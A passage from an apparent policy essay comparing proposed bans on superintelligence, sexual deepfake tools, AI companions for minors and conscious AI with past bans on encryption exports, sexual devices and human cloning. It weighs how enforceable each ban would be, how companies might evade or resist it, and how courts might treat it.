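| Available substitutes | Partial: current models and narrow AI | Few that are lawful | Many, including general chatbots | Many: unconscious systems can do the same work |
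| Willing hosts | Few, but they include the leading countries | Many | Many | Probably many, but few would seek the work |

Bans on general capability most resemble the encryption controls. In both cases, companies already had customers, and the government was worried about foreign rivals and wanted to control knowledge, among other things. Both also prompted forecasts of permanent damage to American industry, and the encryption companies' forecasts were too pessimistic.

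A ban on superintelligence would differ from the encryption export rules in two main ways. Encryption programs ran on any computer, so governments had no scarce component to control, whereas advanced AI still depends on chips that few companies can make. An AI ban would therefore be easier to enforce as long as large training runs remain necessary. But the encryption rules left Americans free to make and use any encryption they liked at home, so companies could obey the law and keep growing. A ban on superintelligence would close the home market too, giving companies more reason to resist it or leave. The encryption record can't show how many would.

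Bans on sexual deepfake tools and AI companions for minors would most closely resemble some American states' bans on sexual devices. The products already exist, the affected companies are small or can keep most of their customers, and sellers can relabel what they offer. A deepfake service might call itself a photo editor, and a companion app might call itself a tutor or a game. A ban may mainly affect well-known companies with something to lose. In October 2025 Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended conversations for under-18s. No federal ban required this, although the company faced lawsuits from parents.

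Payment firms and app stores could hold back sexual deepfake tools and AI companions for minors, as payment firms did with sexual devices, but neither would do much about people who run free software at home. The harms also differ. The device bans mainly restricted what consenting adults could buy, which is why some courts struck them down. Sexual deepfakes have victims who did not consent, and companions for minors involve children, so bans on them should get more public support and may be more likely to survive in court.

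A ban on systems built to be conscious looks most like the bans on human cloning. Few companies have a product to defend, the idea makes many people uneasy, and most customers would be just as happy with a machine that felt nothing. Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to meeting the conditions under which early bans seemed to work. But its success would be weak evidence that bans redirect investment, because those same conditions might have kept investors away without a ban.

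Detecting violations would be much harder than it was for cloning, however. A genetic test can show whether a child is a clone, but researchers have no accepted test for whether a machine is conscious. Metzinger's moratorium would also cover work that knowingly risks creating consciousness, and some people think ordinary general-purpose models might become conscious as they grow more capable. If a regulator agreed with them, the moratorium would apply to the same companies, chips and investments as a ban on superintelligence, and the comparison with cloning would no longer hold.
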